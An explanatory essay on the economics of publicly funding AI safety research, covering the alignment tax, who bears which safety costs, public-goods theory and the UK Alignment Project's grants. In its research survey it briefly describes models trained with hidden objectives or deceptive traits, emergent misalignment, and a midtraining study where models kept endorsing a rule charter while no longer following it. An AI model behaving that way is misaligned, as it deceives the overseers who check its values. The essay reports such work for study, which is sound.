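# Public Funding of AI Safety Research: Which Safety Costs It Can Share

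## What it costs to make an AI system safe

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. AI companies do some of this research. Governments, charities and individual donors pay for more of it through grants to universities, non-profit organisations and independent researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the field into assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, keeping control of those systems once they are running, and preparing society for failures and misuse.

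In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes alignment, a branch of AI safety, as research into building and running AI that follows human intent, has no harmful side effects and stays under human control. The institute is a government research body that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

A developer who wants a safe system has to pay for more than research. After researchers find a method that works, someone must fit it to a particular model, run it every day, and perhaps delay a release until the tests are finished. A grant can pay for the research, but how much that helps the developer depends on how large the other costs are.

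### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term alignment tax, or sometimes safety tax, for the extra cost of an AI system that does what its makers intend, compared with an equally capable system whose makers took no such care. Developers bear this cost through additional staff time and computing, a weaker product or a later release. They would have no reason to release an unaligned system if the tax were zero, but if aligning a system made it useless, their only choice would be between an unaligned system and none.

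The alignment researcher Paul Christiano brought the term *alignment tax* into use in a 2019 talk at Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The text appeared the following year as Christiano (2020), *Current work in AI alignment*. According to Wiktionary, which lists no earlier use of the term, Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano distinguished whether an AI system is trying to do what its operator wants from how competent it is. Sometimes a developer can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. The tax is, in Christiano's words, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

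The older version of the idea was about time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned system needs extra code and extra testing, and that its builders cannot always take the fastest route. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as able as people across most kinds of work.) He claimed that a careful project will need at least 50% more time, or two years more, whichever is less, than a project with the same ideas and computers that cuts every corner. He supported this mostly by analogy with space probes that nobody can repair after launch and hospital equipment that must not kill the patient, which take engineers far more effort than they would if failure did not matter. The 50% is a reasoned guess, because nobody had an AGI project to time.

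Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, either by persuading them individually or by arranging an agreement under which they all accept it and none falls behind competitors. The other is to reduce it through research. Researchers could work on kinds of AI that look easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs people can read, until these compete with opaque ones. Or they could take the algorithms developers already use and look for aligned versions that perform about as well.

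Research grants belong to the second remedy, but they do not make the first one unnecessary. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to adopt them.

### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike's post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is the most useful early attempt to put numbers on the alignment tax. Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote it around the end of 2022.

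A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one. Leike proposed measuring it as the percentage of extra computation the aligned model needs, each time it answers, to match the unaligned model's performance. One way to use that computation is best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and the developer's software keeps the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 does twice the work, so its tax is 100%. (Leike's post also gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks. The correct figure is 30%, because the other nine tenths still take one run each, which brings the total computation to 130% of the original amount.) This measure is attractive because extra computation can be priced in money, unlike a few points lost on a benchmark.

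Development taxes are what the developer spends to align a model before release, on researchers, computing, software, and the people who supply feedback. Leike's example was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that the whole effort cost about 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3.

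Computing for the final training runs can have been only a small part of that cost. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that training two versions of its largest model took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a million billion operations a second for a day.) Together, the two runs used under 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. If Leike's range is right, most of the money went on people, data, software and experiments. Leike also thought that most of the cost did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times smaller would have taken a similar effort.

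The last of the three is the time-to-deployment tax, the calendar time between having a trained model and having one fit for release. For GPT-3, this took OpenAI about nine months. By the time of the post, the company could produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it had data and code to reuse.

These figures are old, since GPT-3 came out in 2020, and they describe one company's first product of this kind. The 5–20% figure is therefore no guide to the cost of aligning a model in 2026.

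Even then, there was not always a performance tax. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave models Python programming problems with and without a prompt that cast the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did noticeably better with it. Ouyang and colleagues first saw InstructGPT's scores fall on several public language tests, then recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original kind of training back in. The model still trailed GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation, but Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

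Customers want a model that follows instructions, so this sort of alignment partly pays for itself. Refusals may instead drive customers away. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The safeguards hindered some legitimate uses, and more people adopted the competitors. As Leike points out, the products also differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not be the reason.

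### Who pays, and how often

Leike sorted the costs by the form they take. For a question about funding, it matters more who has to pay each cost and whether it recurs. The development tax combines two costs that differ in this way: finding out that a method works at all, and getting it to work on one's own model. OpenAI did both for InstructGPT. A company that read the paper afterwards could skip much of the first, but it still had to hire people to compare answers, write its own software and test the result.

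So it helps to split the development tax in two. A developer's safety cost is then

safety cost = F + I + U + D

where the letters stand for the following.

- F is the discovery cost, the one-time cost of finding a safety method that works.
- I is the installation cost: what each developer spends to adapt a known method to its own model and to check that it works there.
- U is the use cost, which recurs with every use of the model. It includes extra computation, lost performance and wrongly refused requests. Permanent best-of-2 sampling would be a pure case.
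- D is the delay cost, meaning the revenue and competitive position that the developer loses while safety work holds back a release.

Research grants pay for F, the cost of finding a safeguard. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025, has raised £27m and chosen its first 60 projects. It funds researchers' time and computing power. Such grants do not reimburse a company for running a safeguard on every request or for launching three months late.

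Calling F a one-time cost is a simplification. Leike agreed that a solution would be a one-time cost if it kept working on models of any capability, but expected the techniques available at the time to fail on more capable models. Some of F would then have to be spent again. The cost of installation may not stay constant either. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured how the effort of correcting a model grows with its size. The results differed by risk and did not settle the question for the most advanced systems.

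I and U strongly affect whether anyone adopts a method after it is discovered. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures the safety tax by exactly these two factors, the complexity of implementing a technique and the loss of general ability, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques that do well on both. It proposes adding synthetic data to the model's existing training data, so developers don't have to implement a new algorithm.

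### A worked example

The following example and all its figures are invented. Suppose F is $60m, I is $2m, U is 5% of what a developer spends each year on running its models, and D is zero. One developer spends $1,000m a year on running its models and another spends $20m.

| First year, in $m | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 1,000 | 20 |
| Discovery (F) | 60 | 60 |
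| Installation (I) | 2 | 2 |
| Use (U) | 50 | 1 |
| Delay (D) | 0 | 0 |
| Safety cost if the developer pays F | 112 | 63 |
| Safety cost if the public pays F | 52 | 3 |

When the public pays for the discovery, each developer saves $60m, which is a little over half of the first year's bill for the large developer and 95% for the small one. That lowers the bill from about 11% to about 5% of running costs for the large developer, and from 315% to 15% for the small one. No company would spend three times its running costs on a single safety method, so the small developer would go without it if the public didn't pay for the discovery.

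The gap widens with time because F and I are paid off in the first year, while U continues. Over five years the large developer spends $312m, of which $250m is use cost. If the public pays F, that total falls by only 19%. The small developer spends $67m over the same period, or $7m if the public pays F.

The two developers' remaining costs after the grant also differ. Two thirds of the small developer's remaining first-year bill is installation, so it would gain most from ready-made software and help with testing. Nearly all of the large developer's remaining bill is use cost. No research grant pays that directly, but a grant can fund the search for a method that is cheaper to run, which is Christiano's second remedy. Although shared discovery relieves small developers most, a discovery that lowers the use cost is worth far more in dollars to large ones. If a further discovery cut U from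 5% of running costs to 2%, the large developer would save $30m a year and the small one $0.6m.

Setting D at zero overstates the share of safety costs that grants can cover. If the large developer's revenue only matched its running costs, a one-month delay would cost it about $83m in sales, more than all of F.

The table also doesn't show how much the two developers could save together. If each looks for the method alone, they spend a total of $120m to learn the same thing, which a grant could have funded once for $60m. One company could instead pay the $60m and publish what it found, but its competitor would then avoid that cost, so each has a reason to wait for the other.

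## Why companies may pay too little for safety research that others can use

Long before companies sold AI systems, economists described the problem of companies waiting for each other to pay for a discovery. Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow published a more general treatment three years later. Both worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and both thought a free market would spend too little on research.

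### Costly to find, cheap to reuse

A carmaker that doubles its output needs about twice as much steel, but it can keep using the same paint recipe. Knowledge does not run out with use, and passing it on costs little. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argues that everyone who could benefit from a discovery should therefore have it for no more than the cost of passing it on, but that a company that gives its discoveries away earns nothing from them and has no reason to look for more. If the company charges for them, it has a reason to do the research, but some people who could have used the results will go without.

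Charging for information is also hard in practice. A buyer cannot tell what it is worth before seeing it, and afterwards has no need to pay. The first customer can pass it on to others. A company can keep a discovery to itself, but competitors will learn some of it from the company's products and from employees they hire away. Patents solve only part of this problem. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a metal resists heat. The discoverer might charge firms that use the metal for this purpose, but could hardly charge a chemist who hears the news and starts testing similar metals.

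Safety findings can spread to competitors in the same way. A developer might spend a year on experiments and learn that a popular training method hides a model's faults instead of removing them. Competitors would only have to hear the result to avoid spending a year on the same experiments.

Risk further discourages companies from funding research, since any project may find nothing. Arrow thought companies could not insure themselves against failure, because such insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed. He expected the shortfall in funding to be largest in basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research. He proposed that governments or other nonprofit bodies finance research.

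Arguments about AI safety often use two terms from this literature. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily keep others from using it. A published safety method is both, while a secret one is non-rival but excludable. A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to parties who did not pay for it, including competitors.

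Economists have tried to measure spillovers by comparing what research earns for the company that does it with what it earns for society. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) puts the private return on industrial research at about 20–30% a year and the return to society at about 50% on average, with estimates from 20% to 100%. It describes these figures as quite imprecise. They are also old and cover industrial research in general, so they support the claim that spillovers are large but don't show how large they are for AI safety.

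Nelson's second reason for preferring universities and public laboratories to company laboratories was that they are more used to making their findings fully public. Nelson also opposed patents on basic scientific findings, because a patent holder can decide who gets to build on them. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of this but had come to see the market-failure argument as incomplete, because showing that markets do something badly does not explain what universities do well. That logic seems right to me for any funder, since a shortfall in company research is a reason to consider grants but does not show whether a particular grant will produce anything useful.

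### What companies do when rivals benefit

In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) tested the theory using data from 1980 to 2015 on 800,000 scientific publications by companies and the patents that cited them. The citations roughly show whether a company's research contributed to its own inventions or to a competitor's. Companies did more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals used it.

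Rivals' use of company research has also grown. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), a summary of the same study, patents in 1990 were as likely to cite a company's own research as research by its rivals. By 2015, they were twice as likely to cite rivals' research. According to the same summary, US businesses spent $337 billion on research and development in 2018, but only a fifth of it went to research.

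This is good evidence that companies invest less in research when competitors profit from it. The evidence is weaker for AI safety because a developer can adopt a published safety method without patenting anything, and patent citations would then miss the spillover.

Terence Kealey argues in a 1996 book, reviewed in *Issues in Science and Technology*'s *A Science Funding Contrarian*, that science would do better without government support. One concern about public funding is crowding out, in which private spending on something falls because public money now pays for it. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of public support for computing research in the United States, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to research subsidies but finds that the evidence still favours the presumption that markets alone spend too little. Public research also does not always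 reach companies as freely as Arrow's argument might suggest. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) found that companies responded little or not at all to advances in abstract knowledge alone.

### Three problems, and what a grant can do about each

People who say that the market provides too little safety may mean that rivals share the benefit of a discovery, that several developers pay for the same discovery, or that outsiders suffer the harm when a system fails. A research grant addresses some of these problems better than others. The example of the large and the small developer, in which a safety method costs $60m to discover, shows why. The other figures used here are also invented.

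Suppose the method is worth $50m to each developer after the costs of installing and running it. The discovery is worth $100m to the two together, but neither will spend $60m to gain $50m. The one that paid might gain even less than $50m, because once its competitor has the same method, customers have no safety reason to prefer its product. A grant directly solves this problem of spillovers to rivals, because the public pays the $60m and both developers get the method.

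Suppose that the method is worth $80m to each developer. Either would pay for it alone, and if they work in secret, both may pay for the same work. A grant can prevent this duplication only if the researchers publish before the companies have done the work themselves and the companies trust the result. Some repetition is worth paying for, because a second team may catch the first team's mistake. Arrow also recommended starting with a wide variety of studies when nobody knows which approach will work.

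Harm to outsiders is a different problem, because a company that doesn't bear the harm may not use a safety method it already has. In the example, the large developer would pay $252m over five years to install and run the safeguard, even if the discovery were free. If the safeguard saves the company $150m in lawsuits and lost customers, and saves other people $400m in harm, society would gain $298m from its use, but the company would lose $102m. Paying for the discovery would not reduce that loss. Fines or legal liability could give the company a reason to use the safeguard by making it pay for more of the harm, or a rule could require its use.

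A grant might still help indirectly if it led researchers to a cheaper method. If using the safeguard cost 2% of running costs, the company would pay $102m over five years, which is less than the $150m it saves. It would then adopt the safeguard without any fine. But this depends on the researchers succeeding and on the company bearing at least some of the harm.

### What happens after the discovery

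A company that gets its safety research for free usually has no reason to charge its customers less. A company that wants to maximise its profit sets its price by comparing what customers will pay with what it costs to serve them. The $60m it spent last year on a discovery is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover whatever it does now. Serving one more request costs the same whether the company or the government paid for the discovery.

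The discovery cost matters earlier, when the company decides whether to do the work. It also affects how much money the company has left to compete with. A developer that avoids a $60m bill can spend the money on computing or staff, or on releasing its next model sooner. This matters most to a company that cannot easily borrow, such as the small developer in the example.

Licences are an exception. If the discoverer charges others for each use, the cost of the discovery becomes part of their running costs. Arrow showed that the inventor of a method that lowers production costs can charge at most what it saves, since firms can always go back to the old method. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the small developer's use cost from $1m a year to $0.4m. Its owner could charge up to $0.6m a year. At that price, the small developer would be no better off than before. If a grant had funded the same method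 and the researchers had given it away, the small developer would keep the whole $0.6m a year.

### Could competition produce enough safety?

The opposite view is that companies that compete for customers will pay to make their products safe, because customers avoid products that embarrass them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this idea mathematically. In the model, one company provides an AI system to several client firms that compete with each other. In one example, the clients are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money, but it may give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, which would damage the agency's reputation or lead to a penalty.

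Events in Tsoy's model happen in a fixed order. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, and then bargains with each client separately over the fee for access. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally the clients compete for customers. A client's cost for each unit it sells is

cost per unit = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety training data that the provider collects and k is the amount that the client adds. The provider's data fit the client's business less well than its own, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well they carry over. The number b reflects how expensive accidents are, and β how quickly more data prevent them. Everything else is in a.

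Each client decides how much safety it wants in total and pays for whatever the provider has not already supplied. This total is generally more than would maximise the whole industry's profits, because a client that has fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors. The client gains from this, but much of its gain is business that other firms in the industry lose.

Under Tsoy's formulas, clients can aim for more safety data than is best for industry profit but less than is best once the benefit to customers from cheaper products also counts. With five clients, β equal to 1 and moderately interchangeable products (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each client aims for about 53% more than the industry's best level and about 3% less than the broader one. If the products are closer substitutes, at 0.8, clients exceed the industry's best level by about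 91% and the broader one by about 9%.

The provider may spend too little on safety because it pays for the work before bargaining with its clients, and can then recover only part of the value through its fees. Suppose a provider charges by subscription, has half of the bargaining power, and has data that carry over with a ρ of 0.5. If its clients also add safety data of their own, it collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The clients would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but they negotiate one at a time.

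In this situation the provider's low spending makes safety more expensive, because five clients separately buy what the provider could have supplied to all of them. The products are no less safe, since each client makes up the difference. Subsidizing the clients makes the products safer, but subsidizing the provider does so only when it already supplies so much that the clients add nothing. Until then, the clients cut back as the provider does more.

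These results challenge the assumption that competition always erodes safety, but they cover a limited part of the problem. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The clients care about accidents because accidents cost them money, and the main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers. The spending is also closer to applying known methods than to discovering new ones, since everyone in the model already knows how to make an AI system safer and only has to pay for the data. The model has a single provider, so no rival laboratory could copy a discovery. Competition between travel agencies may well make their chatbots more polite and careful without leading to the research that would prevent a disaster.

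### What companies choose to study

If companies pay mainly for safety research that benefits them, their publications should show it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the topic that fitted it best.

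| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internal workings) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
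| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 |

The top four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. Human feedback has the most papers, as one would expect if companies favour research that improves their products, since human feedback makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer. Interpretability fits this explanation less well because its commercial benefits are indirect and most of the papers on it came from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain the number of interpretability papers better than general business incentives do.

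The count leaves out work that companies kept private, which may be common in robustness research because publishing it can help attackers. The zero for multi-agent safety is too low because the search terms and the rule that the first author had to work at one of the companies excluded some of DeepMind's research on how AI agents cooperate.

Delaney and colleagues then asked whether reputation, regulation or a more useful product would give companies a reason to do more on each topic. They named three topics that might progress slowly without outside money. Model organisms are AI systems that researchers build with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it. A company might fear that such work would alarm the public or count against it in court. Multi-agent safety concerns what happens when AI systems interact, and it may be hard to tell whose system caused a failure. Safety by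 design is the search for kinds of AI that are safer from the start, perhaps with mathematical proofs, and it may take many years to produce useful results.

The forecast has not held up well for model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams of researchers try to discover what it was. The same year, OpenAI researchers published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, about models that behave badly in many situations after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Companies also did some work on multi-agent safety. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals with the risks of advanced abilities that emerge from groups of cooperating agents. None of these papers is about safety by design.

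Three papers show that companies did not ignore a topic, but measuring how its share of the research changed would take a new count of papers from 2025 and 2026 using the same rules. Until then, a funder should be wary of treating the 2024 list as a list of gaps, since companies can change direction faster than a grant programme can.

Outside funders may have reason to support a topic even when it is popular with companies. Safety evaluations were the fourth most common topic, but Delaney and colleagues still see a case for outside funding because a company has an incentive to design tests that its own models will pass. The public would then be paying for independent evaluation, a reason for funding that has little to do with spillovers.

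### Is AI safety a global public good?

Campaigners and international bodies have extended the economists' term, calling AI safety a global public good, like a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) finds that the description fits much of the knowledge that safety research produces. One country can use a testing method without leaving less of it for others, and researchers in the field have usually shared their papers and code openly. Countries and companies can therefore wait for others to pay for the research, as they can with cuts in carbon emissions.

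The description fits the resources needed to produce that knowledge much less well. Computing power, research money and specialist staff are all limited, and whoever has them can keep others from using them. Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Understanding better how a model works, for example, may help a developer both supervise it and build a stronger one. Governments that see AI as a contest with other countries may therefore want to keep the results of such research secret. Blomquist and colleagues think that some work is easier to separate from capabilities, including tools that detect harmful content, procedures for responding to incidents, and ways to shut a system down.

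They also worry about the effect of the phrase. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and countries that build the most advanced systems may find it easier to avoid theirs. Companies might invest less if they expect to have to share their findings. Poorer countries, which had little part in creating the risks, may suspect that safety requirements will slow their development.

Free-riding is not inevitable, either. Blomquist and colleagues draw on the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, whose members gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others do. The large developer in the example could be in this position. Cutting its use cost to 2% of running costs would save it $150m over five years, so paying $60m for the research would be worthwhile even if its small competitor got the result for free.

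How much a discovery can achieve also depends on the safety problem. One breakthrough can solve some problems for everyone, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that new methods of formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) may be an example. Other problems resemble disease control, where an outbreak in the country with the weakest health system can spread to all the others. If one careless developer can cause worldwide harm, a published method protects people only while that developer uses it.

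## How government grant programmes work and what they have paid for

Most government programmes for safety research invite researchers to propose projects, then fund the best proposals for a year or two. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads, is a good example of the whole process because the institute published its rules and timetable in advance, and research it funded has begun to appear.

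### From the call to the awards

The UK government launched the project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15m. According to the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project offered grants of up to £1m, up to £5m in cloud-computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital for companies with alignment products. Researchers in any country could apply through a university, non-profit or company.

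The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage application. Applicants had six weeks to send in a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and when, and 200 on the budget. The institute gave itself one week to draw up a shortlist. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to write a full proposal with a research sponsor, an expert whom the institute assigned to help improve it. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that judged the full proposals, so they could not argue for their own applicants. A proposal had to meet all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and a capable team. The project's partners, which include AI companies, could also score proposals by their own criteria.

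More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and funded 60 of them, a success rate of about 7.5%. By then the fund had grown to £27m, partly because OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, so the average award was about £450,000. If a researcher costs £120,000 a year with overheads (an assumed figure), the average award pays for two researchers for just under two years.

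About 700 of the unsuccessful applicants filled in only a short form, so the low success rate wasted less of researchers' time than such rates often do. Of those who wrote a full proposal, 59% got a grant. The winners were less international than the applicants. They came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

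The government announced the awards in February 2026, a little under seven months after the launch. UK AISI had planned to tell applicants by 19 November 2025, though the winners may have heard before the public announcement. A developer working at the pace Leike described at OpenAI could prepare two models for release while a researcher waited for an answer.

One of the winners is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The institute had told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review of their ideas onwards. But in such a small field, the best-known experts will often be both advisers and applicants.

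### How the money reaches researchers

A grant covers all of a project's eligible costs. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025) lists these as staff, materials, travel, access to software, data and computing, and overheads such as rent. Lobbying, staff training, and equipment mainly for later work are not eligible.

The institute pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A non-profit with an average grant for 18 months would spend about £25,000 a month and be reimbursed later. A university can easily cover that, but a new organisation with three employees may not be able to.

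The grants are also short. UK AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for most projects and four to six months for those it funds directly. At a webinar in August 2025, applicants pointed out that starting within two weeks of signing left no time to recruit. The institute answered that they could build hiring time into their plans and, if necessary, start as late as March 2026. It would also pay for PhD students while they worked on a project, but not for a full four-year PhD. These terms suit teams that already have staff and a method. A mathematician who needs three years to find out whether an idea works would have to look for more money partway through.

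Besides funding, researchers get advice from the institute's alignment experts, typically in monthly calls, and the project offers credits for cloud computing and commercial AI models. Access to computing is a particular problem for universities, because many safety experiments require training or running large models.

The chip company NVIDIA has pledged far more computing than the Alignment Project did. *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company promised British researchers $250m worth over five years, for work on topics including the safety of AI agents and the security of open models. That is $50m a year, more than the £27m (about $36m) in the Alignment Project's whole first round. But researchers cannot pay salaries with computing, and in October 2026 NVIDIA had not yet settled which British cloud companies would supply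 it or on what terms.

### What the projects try to find out

LawZero is using its grant to develop a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. To reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims, LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not pursue goals. The system also tracks where information from the web came from and how trustworthy it is, which should help it separate facts from opinions.

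This is safety by design, which companies had largely left alone when Delaney and colleagues counted their papers.

Another grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead people to a good result even when each person follows their own interests. They are studying how an AI system's behaviour changes as it adapts to its users' preferences, and what trade-offs follow. They are also studying whether developers can influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

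Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Many different parameter settings can fit the same training data, and it is hard to predict which one today's optimisers will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose results follow a known probability distribution. The project will test whether this method works on models of a meaningful size, and whether researchers can use it to steer training towards aligned solutions.

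All three grants pay for discovery, but if the projects succeeded, developers would face very different costs to use the results. A company could probably adopt better rules for a system's memory without retraining the model. A new optimiser would change how the company trains every future model, and Scientist AI would mean building a different kind of system. The project that needs the smallest grant could be the most expensive for a developer to adopt.

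### An early result

The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, a large donor formerly called Open Philanthropy, jointly funded *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026). The paper examined a safety method that looks cheap to install.

Developers usually train a model first on a huge amount of text and later on examples of the behaviour they want. Alignment midtraining adds a stage between these two, using many documents that describe the rules or motives the model should have. Developers hope the model will then also behave well in situations that the later examples do not cover. Like the method in *Alignment Pretraining*, midtraining needs extra data but no new algorithm.

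To test it, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which a model chooses one of five ships for each trading voyage. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. Finally, they gave the models cases in which the two led to different choices.

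The documents worked as intended at first. After training on documents about the charter, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter in 90% of cases. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the later examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. The opposite change had a smaller effect, reducing profit-seeking from 92% to 46% in the model trained on documents about profit.

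Like the original, the altered model showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often in conversation, but now mostly did not follow it. A developer who checked the model by asking about its values would have missed the change.

In another experiment, the later examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a version that had never seen the charter documents. A smaller model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, followed them in 37% of cases with the documents and 26% without. Midtraining helped, but not enough to rely on for rules that the examples leave out. The benefit was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing a model obeying them.

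These findings suggest that the method costs more than the price of the extra documents, because the developer would also have to search the later training data for a few contradictory examples and test how the model acts. Baines and colleagues point out that AI companies may do midtraining differently, and the experiment used one invented task and a shorter training process than companies use. The result is still a good example of what grants can buy, because a warning that a cheap method is fragile is useful to every developer but isn't a product any of them could sell.

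One paper provides little evidence about the value of the other projects. A two-year grant that started in early 2026 will run until early 2028.

### The second round

When UK AISI announced the first awards, it said that applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. Its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, the institute had posted a notice on *The Alignment Project* saying that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

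The notice gives no explanation. Part of the reason may be that the people who ran the programme left. The institute's Alignment Team had run the Alignment Project. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, announced a new non-profit called Resolution with researchers from that team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies mathematics to alignment.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving describes working at the institute as a favourite job, gives family reasons for moving back to California, and plans to stay on as an adviser. Irving also thinks friction with the rest of government had decreased in many ways. So the departures are weak evidence that government is a bad place to do this work, though they show how much a programme can depend on a few people.

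Resolution's plans are also an argument against relying only on small grants. Its founders think that progress in one area of alignment theory often fills a gap in another, but that researchers in separate organisations share ideas too slowly. If these researchers talk every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have few chances to build on each other's work. A large organisation can also spread the cost of security across many projects, and AI companies may refuse to give their best models to outsiders without that security.

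The Alignment Project spread its money widely, as Arrow advised, funding fields from mathematics to cognitive science. Resolution wants to keep that variety within a single organisation. It hopes to raise $100m to $150m at first, about three to four times the Alignment Project's first round. There are no results yet to show which arrangement produces more.

Resolution's founders also say that there are too few experienced researchers to lead new organisations, which limits what any funder can do. They admit that Resolution may worsen this shortage by hiring some of those researchers. If they are right about the shortage, doubling the grants would not double the research, at least until more people had learned to do it.

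### How other public programmes differ

UK AISI's other grant programmes offered smaller sums. Its first programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supports 20 projects on what can go wrong when hospitals, energy grids or financial markets depend on AI. Cummings (2026) reports that each project received up to £200,000, about £4m in total. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on problems such as cyber-attacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists a timetable of about ten weeks at most from application to decision for this fund.

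The Challenge Fund also asked for research that would not happen without the grant. This is a sensible but weak protection against crowding out, because every applicant has a reason to say that the work depends on the money, and the institute can hardly check what would have happened otherwise.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency for ambitious and risky research, builds each programme around one idea. Its Safeguarded AI programme is based on the idea that mathematical methods can provide strong assurances about what an AI system will do. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that the programme's £59m was far more than the Alignment Project's initial funding. A single large programme can pursue an idea for longer than a £450,000 grant can, but the agency loses much more money if the idea is wrong.

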